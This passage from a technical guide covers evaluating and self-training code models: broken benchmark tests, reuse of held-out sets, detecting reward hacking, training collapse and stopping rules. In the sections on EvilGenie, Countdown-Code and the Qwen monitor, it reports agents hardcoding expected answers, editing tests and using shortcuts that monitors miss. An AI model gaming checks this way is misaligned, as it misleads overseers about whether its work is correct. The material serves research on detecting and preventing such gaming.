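OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of that benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with human supervision judged 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers judged 34.1% broken. In one task, the example in the instructions has one space at the start of a line but the hidden test requires two, so a model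 that follows the instructions will fail.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Some of these researchers work at Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark. For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, so 480 is not a count of unfair tasks. But 141 tasks had tests that required something the instructions never mentioned.

Auditors disagree about which kind of fault is most common. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that overly lenient tests were the main problem in an audit of 100 random tasks. Dan and colleagues put only 34 tasks in that category, though they counted each task under a single fault. Lenient tests are harder to notice, because nobody complains when a wrong program passes. After the repairs, Rajan had an AI model attack 100 of the remaining tasks and found that the tests for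 23 of them still accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix.

Making hidden tests fair takes a lot of skilled work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours judging the 200 tasks that the last audits had flagged, or about two hours per task. Their rule was that the instructions must state every behaviour the hidden tests check, without revealing how the reference solution achieves it. To check an edited instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the new text. The edit was accepted only if that program passed the hidden tests.

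AI models can reduce the work of writing tests, but someone has to check the tests they write. When Rajan had a model write tests to close known gaps, 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference fix.

After the repairs, the best system solved 99.4% of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The benchmark is now fair but too easy to separate the strongest models, which is another way a hidden test can stop being useful.

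### The best of 50 checkpoints

A held-out check also wears out when people use it to choose between models. Suppose a training run saves 50 versions of a model, called checkpoints, and each would solve exactly half of all possible problems. Someone tests them on 200 held-out problems and keeps the best. If the scores are independent, each has a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

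If 50 models each have a 50% chance of solving any given problem, and each is tested on 200 problems, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model will score about 58%, although it is no better than the rest. On 200 new problems, it would score about 50%.

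The next table shows the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of checkpoints and problems.

| Checkpoints compared | 200 problems | 2,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

Neighbouring checkpoints in a real run make many of the same mistakes, so picking the highest score inflates the result less than it would if the scores were independent. If some checkpoints are truly better, part of the top checkpoint's lead is also real. But luck can change a model's score even without further training. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which single-run pass@1 varied by up to 6 points between runs.

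Choosing once from a fixed set causes less error than repeated tuning, which is more common. People see a score, change the training settings, test again and keep the changes that helped, so each decision depends on earlier scores from the same 200 problems. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. After k submissions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k, compared with √(log k) if the teams had fixed all their submissions in advance. Going from 50 submissions to 5,000 multiplies √k by 10 and √(log k) by about 1.5.

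### Revealing less about the held-out set

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. Small improvements due to chance therefore stay hidden, so nobody can build on them. Since scores range from 0 to 100%, a margin of 5 points allows at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions there are.

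For k submissions and n test problems, the error in the best released score is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

They also prove that no method can do better than (log k / n)^(1/2).

The right margin depends on the number of test problems. With 200 problems and a best score so far of 50%, three or four of the 50 equally good checkpoints would beat a 5-point margin by luck. A 10-point margin would lower the chance of any of them doing so to about one in ten, but the Ladder would then also hide a real improvement of 6 points. Another version replaces the fixed margin with a test of whether each improvement is statistically significant, but neither version can make 200 problems as informative as 2,000.

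*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives two other methods. One of them, *Thresholdout*, compares a model's score on its training set with its score on the held-out set. If the two scores are close, it only confirms that they are. If they differ, it returns a value with random noise added. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the scores don't differ too often.

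In self-training, the model will nearly always score higher on the training problems because it has practised on them, so Thresholdout would use up its allowance quickly. It would probably be better to compare two sets of problems kept out of training, looking freely at one and using Thresholdout to protect the other.

Their second method, *SparseValidate*, answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is accuracy at least 55%?" It works because short answers reveal little. After k answers there are at most 2^k histories, so someone could have ended up with at most 2^k different models. If each of these has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the final one has a misleading score with probability at most 2^k × β.

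With 2,000 problems, a standard bound puts the chance that a fixed model's score is off by more than 5 points below 0.01%. Ten yes-or-no answers multiply that bound by 1,024, which still leaves it under 10%. With 200 problems, the bound is 74% before anyone has asked a question, so it gives almost no guarantee. A team can get much of the benefit by checking results rarely, asking only for a yes or no, and recording every check.

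It is less clear how much reuse matters in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to submissions from a real competition, the results were close to those of the ordinary leaderboard because little overfitting had occurred. These methods also address only the effects of chance in which problems were chosen, so a held-out test that wrongly rejects correct programs will still do so no matter how rarely anyone looks at its results.

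### What held-out tests miss

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with an AI judge and human review. The researchers gave 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench to three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They held out a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, and let the agents read and edit the rest.

Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On review, seven were reward hacking, and three used rough shortcuts that don't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts, but three were too slow and one missed an edge case. A rule that treated every such failure as cheating would have misclassified these four.

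The held-out tests also missed three programs by Claude Code that used shortcuts but passed every test. The held-out tests were a random part of the original suite, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. Tests by a different author, or of a different kind, as in SpecBench, should catch more shortcuts.

On the 145 clearly stated problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case. Reviewers mainly read programs that some method had already flagged, so there may be cases that no one found. Contest programs are also short, which makes them easier to judge. Anthropic's 2025 figures, cited by Gabor and colleagues, show how much the choice of check can matter. On tasks prone to reward hacking, held-out tests detected it in 5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic's classifier detected it in 14%. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%.

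Nine of the problems were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI wrote the expected answers directly into their programs on four, three and two of these respectively, compared with one, three and none of the 145 clear problems. The difference is large, although there were few ambiguous problems. Tests that reject correct work can therefore encourage models to game them, as well as discard correct programs.

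### Why a failed hidden test doesn't prove gaming

A program can pass every visible test and fail a hidden one because of an ordinary bug, such as not handling empty lists. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Countdown-Code* and build a task that lets researchers distinguish such bugs from gaming the tests.

In their task, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it earns the reward by passing a test. It can edit both its solution and the test. The researchers used a separate check, which compares the answer with the original puzzle, only for measurement. If a model passes the test with a wrong answer, it must have changed the puzzle or the test, because an untouched test would have rejected the answer.

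When the researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then tried fine-tuning the other six on 15,599 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini before the reinforcement learning. These examples had been filtered with the test, so all of them passed it, but about 1.2% did so by cheating, which the test could not detect. After both stages of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its final attempts, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never cheated.

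Ordinary coding problems have no such exact check. For HumanEval, Khalifa and colleagues therefore gave the model up to three visible tests and had an AI monitor read each program that passed them. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of passing programs that the monitor flagged as reward hacking rose from 4% to 41% over training, even though training did not use HumanEval.

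The remedies differ in the checks they require. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating close to zero and gave the best true accuracy, about 78%. This requires a reliable check, but the check only has to run once, on a fixed dataset. Reducing the reward whenever the model changed a protected file also helped, and a simple file comparison can detect those changes. Instructions forbidding such changes also suppressed cheating, but true accuracy fell to about 40% with the milder wording and to zero with the stricter wording.

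Using the true check to remove examples makes that check part of training. Measuring the result then requires a different check, or at least new problems.

### Changing the checks as the model improves

Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed reward stays useful as a model gets better. The team trained a version of Qwen-Turbo to fix bugs in real projects, with test results as the reward. In a second run, a monitor also read the record of each attempt and lowered the reward when it found a suspicious shortcut. An AI reviewer regularly examined new attempts and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

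The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the other two.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut found | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests, shortcut found | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests | 68.79% | 61.09% |

Late in training, the model trained without the monitor had a sharply falling rate of clean solutions, but its pass rate stayed high. On the tests alone, it scored almost 8 points higher than the model trained with the monitor.

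The improvement is large, but the 0.56% is probably too low. The monitor that measured the shortcuts had also helped train the model, so it was no longer a held-out check. A model that had learned shortcuts the monitor doesn't recognize would get the same score. An attempt that uses a shortcut may also contain a correct fix, so 40.22% may understate what the first model could do. A separate review of a sample of attempts from both models would have helped check both figures.

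The Qwen Team say that a good check has to be efficient enough to use in training, close to what people want, and hard to exploit. Tests are efficient and fairly hard to exploit but cover little of what people want. AI judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and experts are too slow. In the team's work on web pages, judges that read the code or looked at screenshots led the model to write longer and longer code. A judge that operated the finished page did not have this effect.

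Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about benchmarks in *TestJack*. Their system reads each program that passed, writes new tests for requirements the program may have missed, and keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. A second AI model rejects tests that check for anything the task didn't require. Of 4,487 successful attempts on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the remaining tests. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

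These rates depend heavily on the reviewer. Rajan reviewed 1,344 passing patches from the leaderboard of DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, and judged only 12 to be wrong. The programs and methods differed, but the gap between the results is a good reason not to treat either figure as the true error rate.

These studies show that some fixed checks fail, but not that all of them must. The weak MBPP tests in Zhang's experiment, for example, got no leakier over 800 steps. Changing a check also makes it impossible to compare scores from before and after the change. It therefore makes sense to update the reward tests during training but leave at least one held-out check unchanged.

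### Review by people and users

People can notice faults that nobody thought to test. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports a review of AI-written patches by the projects' maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

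Maintainers also care about other qualities of the code, so this doesn't mean that half the patches were wrong. METR also points out that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. The patches came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rate for current agents may be quite different.

Users supply much more feedback. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between a coding assistant and the company's senior engineers, and had an AI model label each of the engineers' replies. After the opening requests, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one.

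Users know what they wanted, which makes their feedback hard to replace. But they can only object to faults they notice, and a subtle bug may not show up for months. Training on their reactions also rewards code that looks good at first sight. Developers who want to use feedback to judge the trained model should therefore keep some of it out of training.

### A recommended division

| Check | What it should contain | What to use it for |
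|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | A few clear examples for each problem | Debugging |
| Hidden reward tests | Many tests, including combinations of features | Rewards and filtering |
| Held-out set for decisions | Other problems, with tests from a different source | Comparing checkpoints and deciding when to stop |
| Final held-out set | New problems that nobody has used before | One measurement at the end |
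| Human review | A random sample of programs that passed | Finding faults that all the tests miss |

All tests should run in a fresh environment that the model can't change, and every hidden requirement should follow from the problem statement. When a held-out check exposes a fault that training should fix, the team can move that check to the reward tests and should replace it with a new one. A team that can't do all this should start with the fresh environment, which mostly takes engineering work, and the final held-out set, which is of little use if it's added after the team has looked at the problems.

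The main objection is that held-out problems and checks can't be used for training. A team with only 500 good problems would lose 40% of them by holding out 200, and its scores on those 200 would still have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If the best checks are held out, the model also can't learn from them, and the Qwen Team's results suggest that it could have learned a lot.

The evidence for the division as a whole is also indirect. SpecBench and EvilGenie tested finished models, and none of these studies compared the full arrangement with a simpler one during self-training. In Zhang's short runs, stricter reward tests made almost no difference. For small experiments like these, one decent hidden suite and one untouched held-out set may well be enough.

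## Watching the run and deciding when to stop

Good tests and a held-out set let someone notice when a run goes wrong, but they don't prevent it. Noticing helps only if an earlier version of the model is still there to go back to.

### A collapse under real tests

Majority-vote training collapsed into template answers because the reward no longer tracked correctness. Lin (2026) reports in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* that a model can also get worse when the reward comes from running its code. (This is not the Lin who co-wrote the Sol-Ver paper.) Lin trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming problems in Python, with an all-or-nothing reward for passing the tests. Most runs used REINFORCE, a simpler method related to GRPO that doesn't compare rewards within a group.

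In one 200-step run, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell to near zero by step 200. The problems came from the same collection throughout, so a change of task can't explain the fall. Lin then restarted training from two saved checkpoints for 20 steps each. The restart from step 50 ended at 81%, and the one from step 150 ended at 0%.

These figures look more dramatic than they are because the long run had only one seed and each step's pass rate came from 16 attempts at a single random problem. One hard problem can therefore look like a collapse. Averaged over all 20 steps, the two restarts scored 27% and 24%. In another experiment, Lin added a penalty for moving away from a reference model. All six 50-step runs with a penalty ended at 10% or below, but the runs that continued from them started at between 56% and 75%. A single reading of 81% or 0% therefore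 means little, but a decline over 150 steps is harder to attribute to chance, so the collapse is believable.

### Stopping early, keeping a memory, or changing the update

Lin's main experiments chained ten runs of 20 steps, each starting from a checkpoint of the one before, and compared three remedies:

- *Early stopping* carries forward the checkpoint with the highest pass rate. It also limits the next run to three steps more than the last one took to peak (but at least 8 steps and at most 20).
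- *Memory between runs*, a system called CARE, looks at how far each run fell from its peak, then decides whether to continue as before, try a shorter run, or reject what happened.
- *GRPO* replaces REINFORCE as the training method.

The table shows average pass@1 at the end of the tenth run, with 95% intervals where Lin gives them.

| Method | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 4.9% (2.1–9.5), 5 seeds | 11.8% (5.2–18.3), 5 seeds |
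| REINFORCE with memory | 9.5% (6.3–12.7), 5 seeds | 13.8% (2.8–27.3), 5 seeds |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 8.2%, 5 seeds | 22.2% (14.1–28.0), 3 seeds |
| GRPO | 6.8%, 4 or 5 seeds | 20.7% (15.7–25.1), 5 seeds |
| GRPO with memory | 4.7%, 4 or 5 seeds | 20.4% (10.9–28.6), 5 seeds |
| GRPO with early stopping | – | 17.0% (0.0–28.1), 3 seeds |

For the 7B model, early stopping and GRPO each did much better than plain REINFORCE, and early stopping used only about half the computing time. GRPO seems to have helped mostly by preserving progress from one run to the next, since within a run, pass@1 still fell from its peak by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 17.6 under REINFORCE.

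Noise probably accounts for part of that 17-point fall. The highest of 20 independent readings is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so readings with a standard deviation of 9 points would produce a gap of about 17 points even if the model never changed. With 16 attempts and a true pass rate of 25%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 11 points, before counting differences in difficulty between problems. Smoothing over several steps would reduce this noise. The same noise may explain why about 78% of the typical fall under REINFORCE happened in a single step, which Lin interprets as a cliff.

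Most of the ranking is uncertain because there are so few seeds. Memory appeared to add 14 points for the 7B model after three seeds, but only 2 after five. For the 3B model, Lin reports an interval of 0.4 to 8.9 points for the benefit of memory, but the resampling method used tends to give intervals that are too narrow with so few seeds. A standard t-interval from the same five differences runs from −2.4 to 11.7, so the benefit could be zero. When Lin combined GRPO with early stopping, two seeds improved by about 3 points, while the third stayed at 33–34% for two runs and was at 0.0% by the end of the tenth.

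It's also unclear whether any of this training helped. None of the 7B averages reached the 25% that Lin reports for the untrained model. But when Lin tested 7B models after five plain REINFORCE runs, they averaged 12.3% on one set of held-out problems and 41.5% on another, even though an untrained 32B model scored similarly on both (37.7% and 34.2%). The experiments are a good reason to save checkpoints and check them often, but they are weak evidence about which remedy is best.

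### When pass@1 rises and something else falls

A run can also damage a model while its pass@1 is still improving. Wu, Li and Liu called this "self-improvement reversal" in *Progress or Regress?* (2024). They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for several rounds on common-sense questions, mathematics and MBPP code, using fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO, or alternating the two. Pass@1 mostly rose for four or five rounds and then levelled off or slipped. The gains on code were small. The best method raised Mistral-7B from 35.2% after the first round to 37.0%.

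Given 64 attempts, the first-round Mistral model could already solve nearly all the problems that later versions newly solved on the first try. With every method, Mistral's correct and incorrect answers both became less varied. After training on school mathematics, the fine-tuned Mistral models got worse at unfamiliar algebra problems, as did those that alternated between methods. DPO improved overall accuracy on the algebra but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

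Two later papers on repeated self-training are consistent with this. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two standard fine-tuning methods improved and then declined over five rounds on medical questions, while a version that collected more hard examples kept improving. *DIVE* (2025) found that a different way of selecting training data kept outputs more varied in every round.

Wu and colleagues did not compare the first and last models' pass@k on a whole test set, so they couldn't say whether the later models had lost the ability to solve some problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. This also happened on three code benchmarks scored by unit tests.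 In one mathematics run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. Sampling from the trained model at a higher temperature didn't close the gap, and a penalty for moving away from the original model lowered pass@128 further.

### Why the range narrows

Suppose a model uses sorting in half its attempts and recursion in the other half. Sorting solves two of three problems, and recursion solves only the third. The model has a 50% chance of solving each problem per attempt, so pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. Sorting earns more reward because it succeeds more often. If its share grows to 90%, pass@1 rises to 63%, but the chance of solving the third problem falls to 10% per attempt and pass@10 drops to 88%.

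Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, turned this into a theorem. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain problems, any change in how often the model uses each strategy that raises pass@1 must lower success on at least one problem. This is because the shares add up to one, so using one strategy more means using another less. The conclusion fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, since the model can then switch to it without lowering success on any of them. The theorem also assumes that each strategy's chance of solving each problem stays fixed. It doesn't cover a model that gets better at recursion itself, so Liu's claim that reinforcement learning can't expand the set of problems a model solves goes further than the proof.

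Variety can shrink even among correct answers. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows GRPO concentrating probability on whichever one was most likely at the start. The model samples that output more often, so training reinforces it more.

The model is at particular risk of losing the ability to solve problems it already solves rarely. If a program is right 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time. The model then learns nothing from that group under GRPO, while updates from easier problems keep changing it. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model on competition mathematics with three seeds. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. In a separate set of problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points on those the original model had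 rarely solved. This breakdown is less reliable than the totals, since the paper's tables list 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones but only about 200 among all problems.

Much of the damage seems to come late, when there is little left to gain. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mathematics model for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%. On two hard benchmarks, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. In one of Zhou's runs, pass@256 also fell, from 70.2% at step 300 to 68.4% at step 1,000, while pass@1 was 25.0% at both steps.

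Yuan and colleagues also respond directly to Yue and colleagues. They found that ordinary training let the model solve some new problems but made it lose a larger number of others. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. Their reward penalizes failures, so a group of eight failed attempts can still change the model. Zhou did almost the opposite, holding the model close to its original behaviour on problems where the original had failed eight times, and pass@256 rose to 73.0%. Nobody has explained why both methods work, but narrowing doesn't look like an unavoidable result of raising pass@1.

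Some researchers doubt that pass@k is the right measure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that at large k it mostly rewards lucky hits, and proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a mathematics answer only if an AI judge also accepts the reasoning, and by that measure the trained model keeps its lead at large k. Yue and colleagues anticipate the objection about luck, arguing that nobody passes a full set of unit tests by guessing. Random guesses do fail, but a plausible wrong program can pass a weak suite, so pass@k for code needs the strictest tests available.

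A loss of pass@k matters a lot to someone who generates many programs and picks one by running tests, but it may not matter to someone who will only ever use the model's first program. It also matters for further self-training, because a filter can't select a program that the model no longer writes.

### What to log

The training attempts already contain many of the warning signs, so a team can log these at every step almost for free:

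- the average reward, and separately the shares of programs that crash, time out or fail a test
- the shares of groups in which every attempt passes and in which every attempt fails
- the average length of the outputs, and how many hit the limit
- entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens
- the number of different programs among those that pass, after standardizing the formatting

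A reasonable schedule for GRPO is to save a checkpoint every 50 steps and test it on 500 held-out problems, with eight attempts at each. Every 100 steps, the team can also make 64 attempts at each of 200 problems to measure pass@64, run a small set of problems chosen to be unfamiliar, and read about 20 programs that passed. With fine-tuning, the team should do all of this after every round. The same tests should be run on the model before training to show whether training helped.

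The pass@1 and pass@64 tests require generating 20,800 programs every 100 steps. That adds about 10% to the programs generated in a run with 2,048 attempts per step, like Zhou's, but about 40% in a run with 512. A small project could test half as often but might miss the peak in pass@1. In Lin's long run, pass@1 peaked around step 50 and was already falling by step 100.

Some combinations of these signals can give early warning. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents rewarded for predicting what would happen next. A rule combining falling entropy, near-perfect predictions and near-maximum length flagged three new collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three collapses is a small sample, and the rule would need changes to work for code. Distance from a recent checkpoint is a poor signal. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement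 Learning* (2026), which used written grading criteria instead of tests, found that this distance shrank after the model had collapsed. A fixed penalty pulled the model back towards the checkpoint while it learned nothing more about the task.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out accuracy is flat | The model is memorizing training problems or exploiting weak tests | Repeat the pre-training audit on programs that now pass. Repair the tests, add new problems, or stop |
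| Reward and held-out accuracy both fall | An unstable update, or a fault in the system that runs the tests | Pause and rerun programs known to be correct. If they pass, roll back and lower the learning rate |
| Pass@1 holds or rises, pass@k falls | Narrowing | Go back to an earlier checkpoint if many attempts matter. Train less on problems the model already solves |
| Rewards within groups stop varying | Problems too easy, too hard or badly tested, or attempts that are nearly identical | Look at which it is. Replace the problems, repair the tests, or roll back |

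*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends similar first checks. For example, when reward rises but evaluation scores fall, it suggests looking at each part of the reward and at what the model is doing. One of Verma's rewards climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Rolling back restores the model but doesn't fix what made it worse. Lin's early-stopping chains returned to the best checkpoint after every run, and one of them still ended at zero. Something else has to change before training resumes, such as the tests, the problems or the learning rate.

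### Setting the threshold

A stopping rule has to distinguish a real fall from chance. Both checkpoints should attempt the same problems, so that differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. For each problem, subtract the old pass rate from the new one. The standard error of the average change is then

standard deviation of the differences / √(number of problems)

If the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 0.9 points with 500 problems and 1.4 points with 200. For pass@64, where each problem is either solved or not, the standard error of the change in the number solved is roughly the square root of the total number of problems gained or lost.

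A fall of more than two standard errors happens by chance about 2.3% of the time. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. Comparing with the best score so far raises that chance further, because the best score was probably inflated by luck. Repeated use of a held-out set inflates scores in the same way. It is therefore better for the team to pause at the first alarm, run both checkpoints again with fresh attempts, and stop only if the second comparison also shows a fall that large.

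This standard error applies to two particular checkpoints. It doesn't show whether one training method is better than another, because a new seed can change the outcome by far more than the standard error. Three of Lin's GRPO chains for the 7B model ended at 11%, 19% and 25%. Small test sets are just as unreliable. Verma found that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when 500 were used.

### One stopping decision

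Suppose a GRPO run produces these invented figures. The standard error of a change in held-out pass@1 is 0.9 points.

| Step | Training reward | Held-out pass@1 | Solved in 64 attempts, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35.0% | 150 |
| 50 | 50% | 40.1% | – |
| 100 | 58% | 44.0% | 146 |
| 150 | 65% | 44.6% | – |
| 200 | 71% | 42.0% | 132 |

At step 150, training reward has risen 7 points since step 100, but held-out accuracy has risen only 0.6 points, which is less than one standard error. This is a good time to read some of the programs that passed, but the gap isn't yet a reason to stop the run.

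At step 200, held-out accuracy is 2.6 points, or 2.9 standard errors, below its best, which was at step 150. The team pauses training and evaluates both checkpoints again. Step 150 now scores 44.1% and step 200 scores 42.0%. The gap has shrunk to 2.1 points, as one would expect if the first peak was partly luck, but it is still 2.3 standard errors, so the team stops the run.

An earlier checkpoint can be a better choice than the one with the highest score. With fresh attempts, step 100 scores 43.8%, which is indistinguishable from step 150's score. The team then measures pass@64 for step 150, which solves 140 of the 200 problems, including 2 that step 100 couldn't solve but not 8 that it could. The net loss of 6 has a standard error of about 3.2, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. Step 100 is the better choice if the model will write many programs per problem or go through another round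 of self-training, but either checkpoint will do if users will only see its first program.
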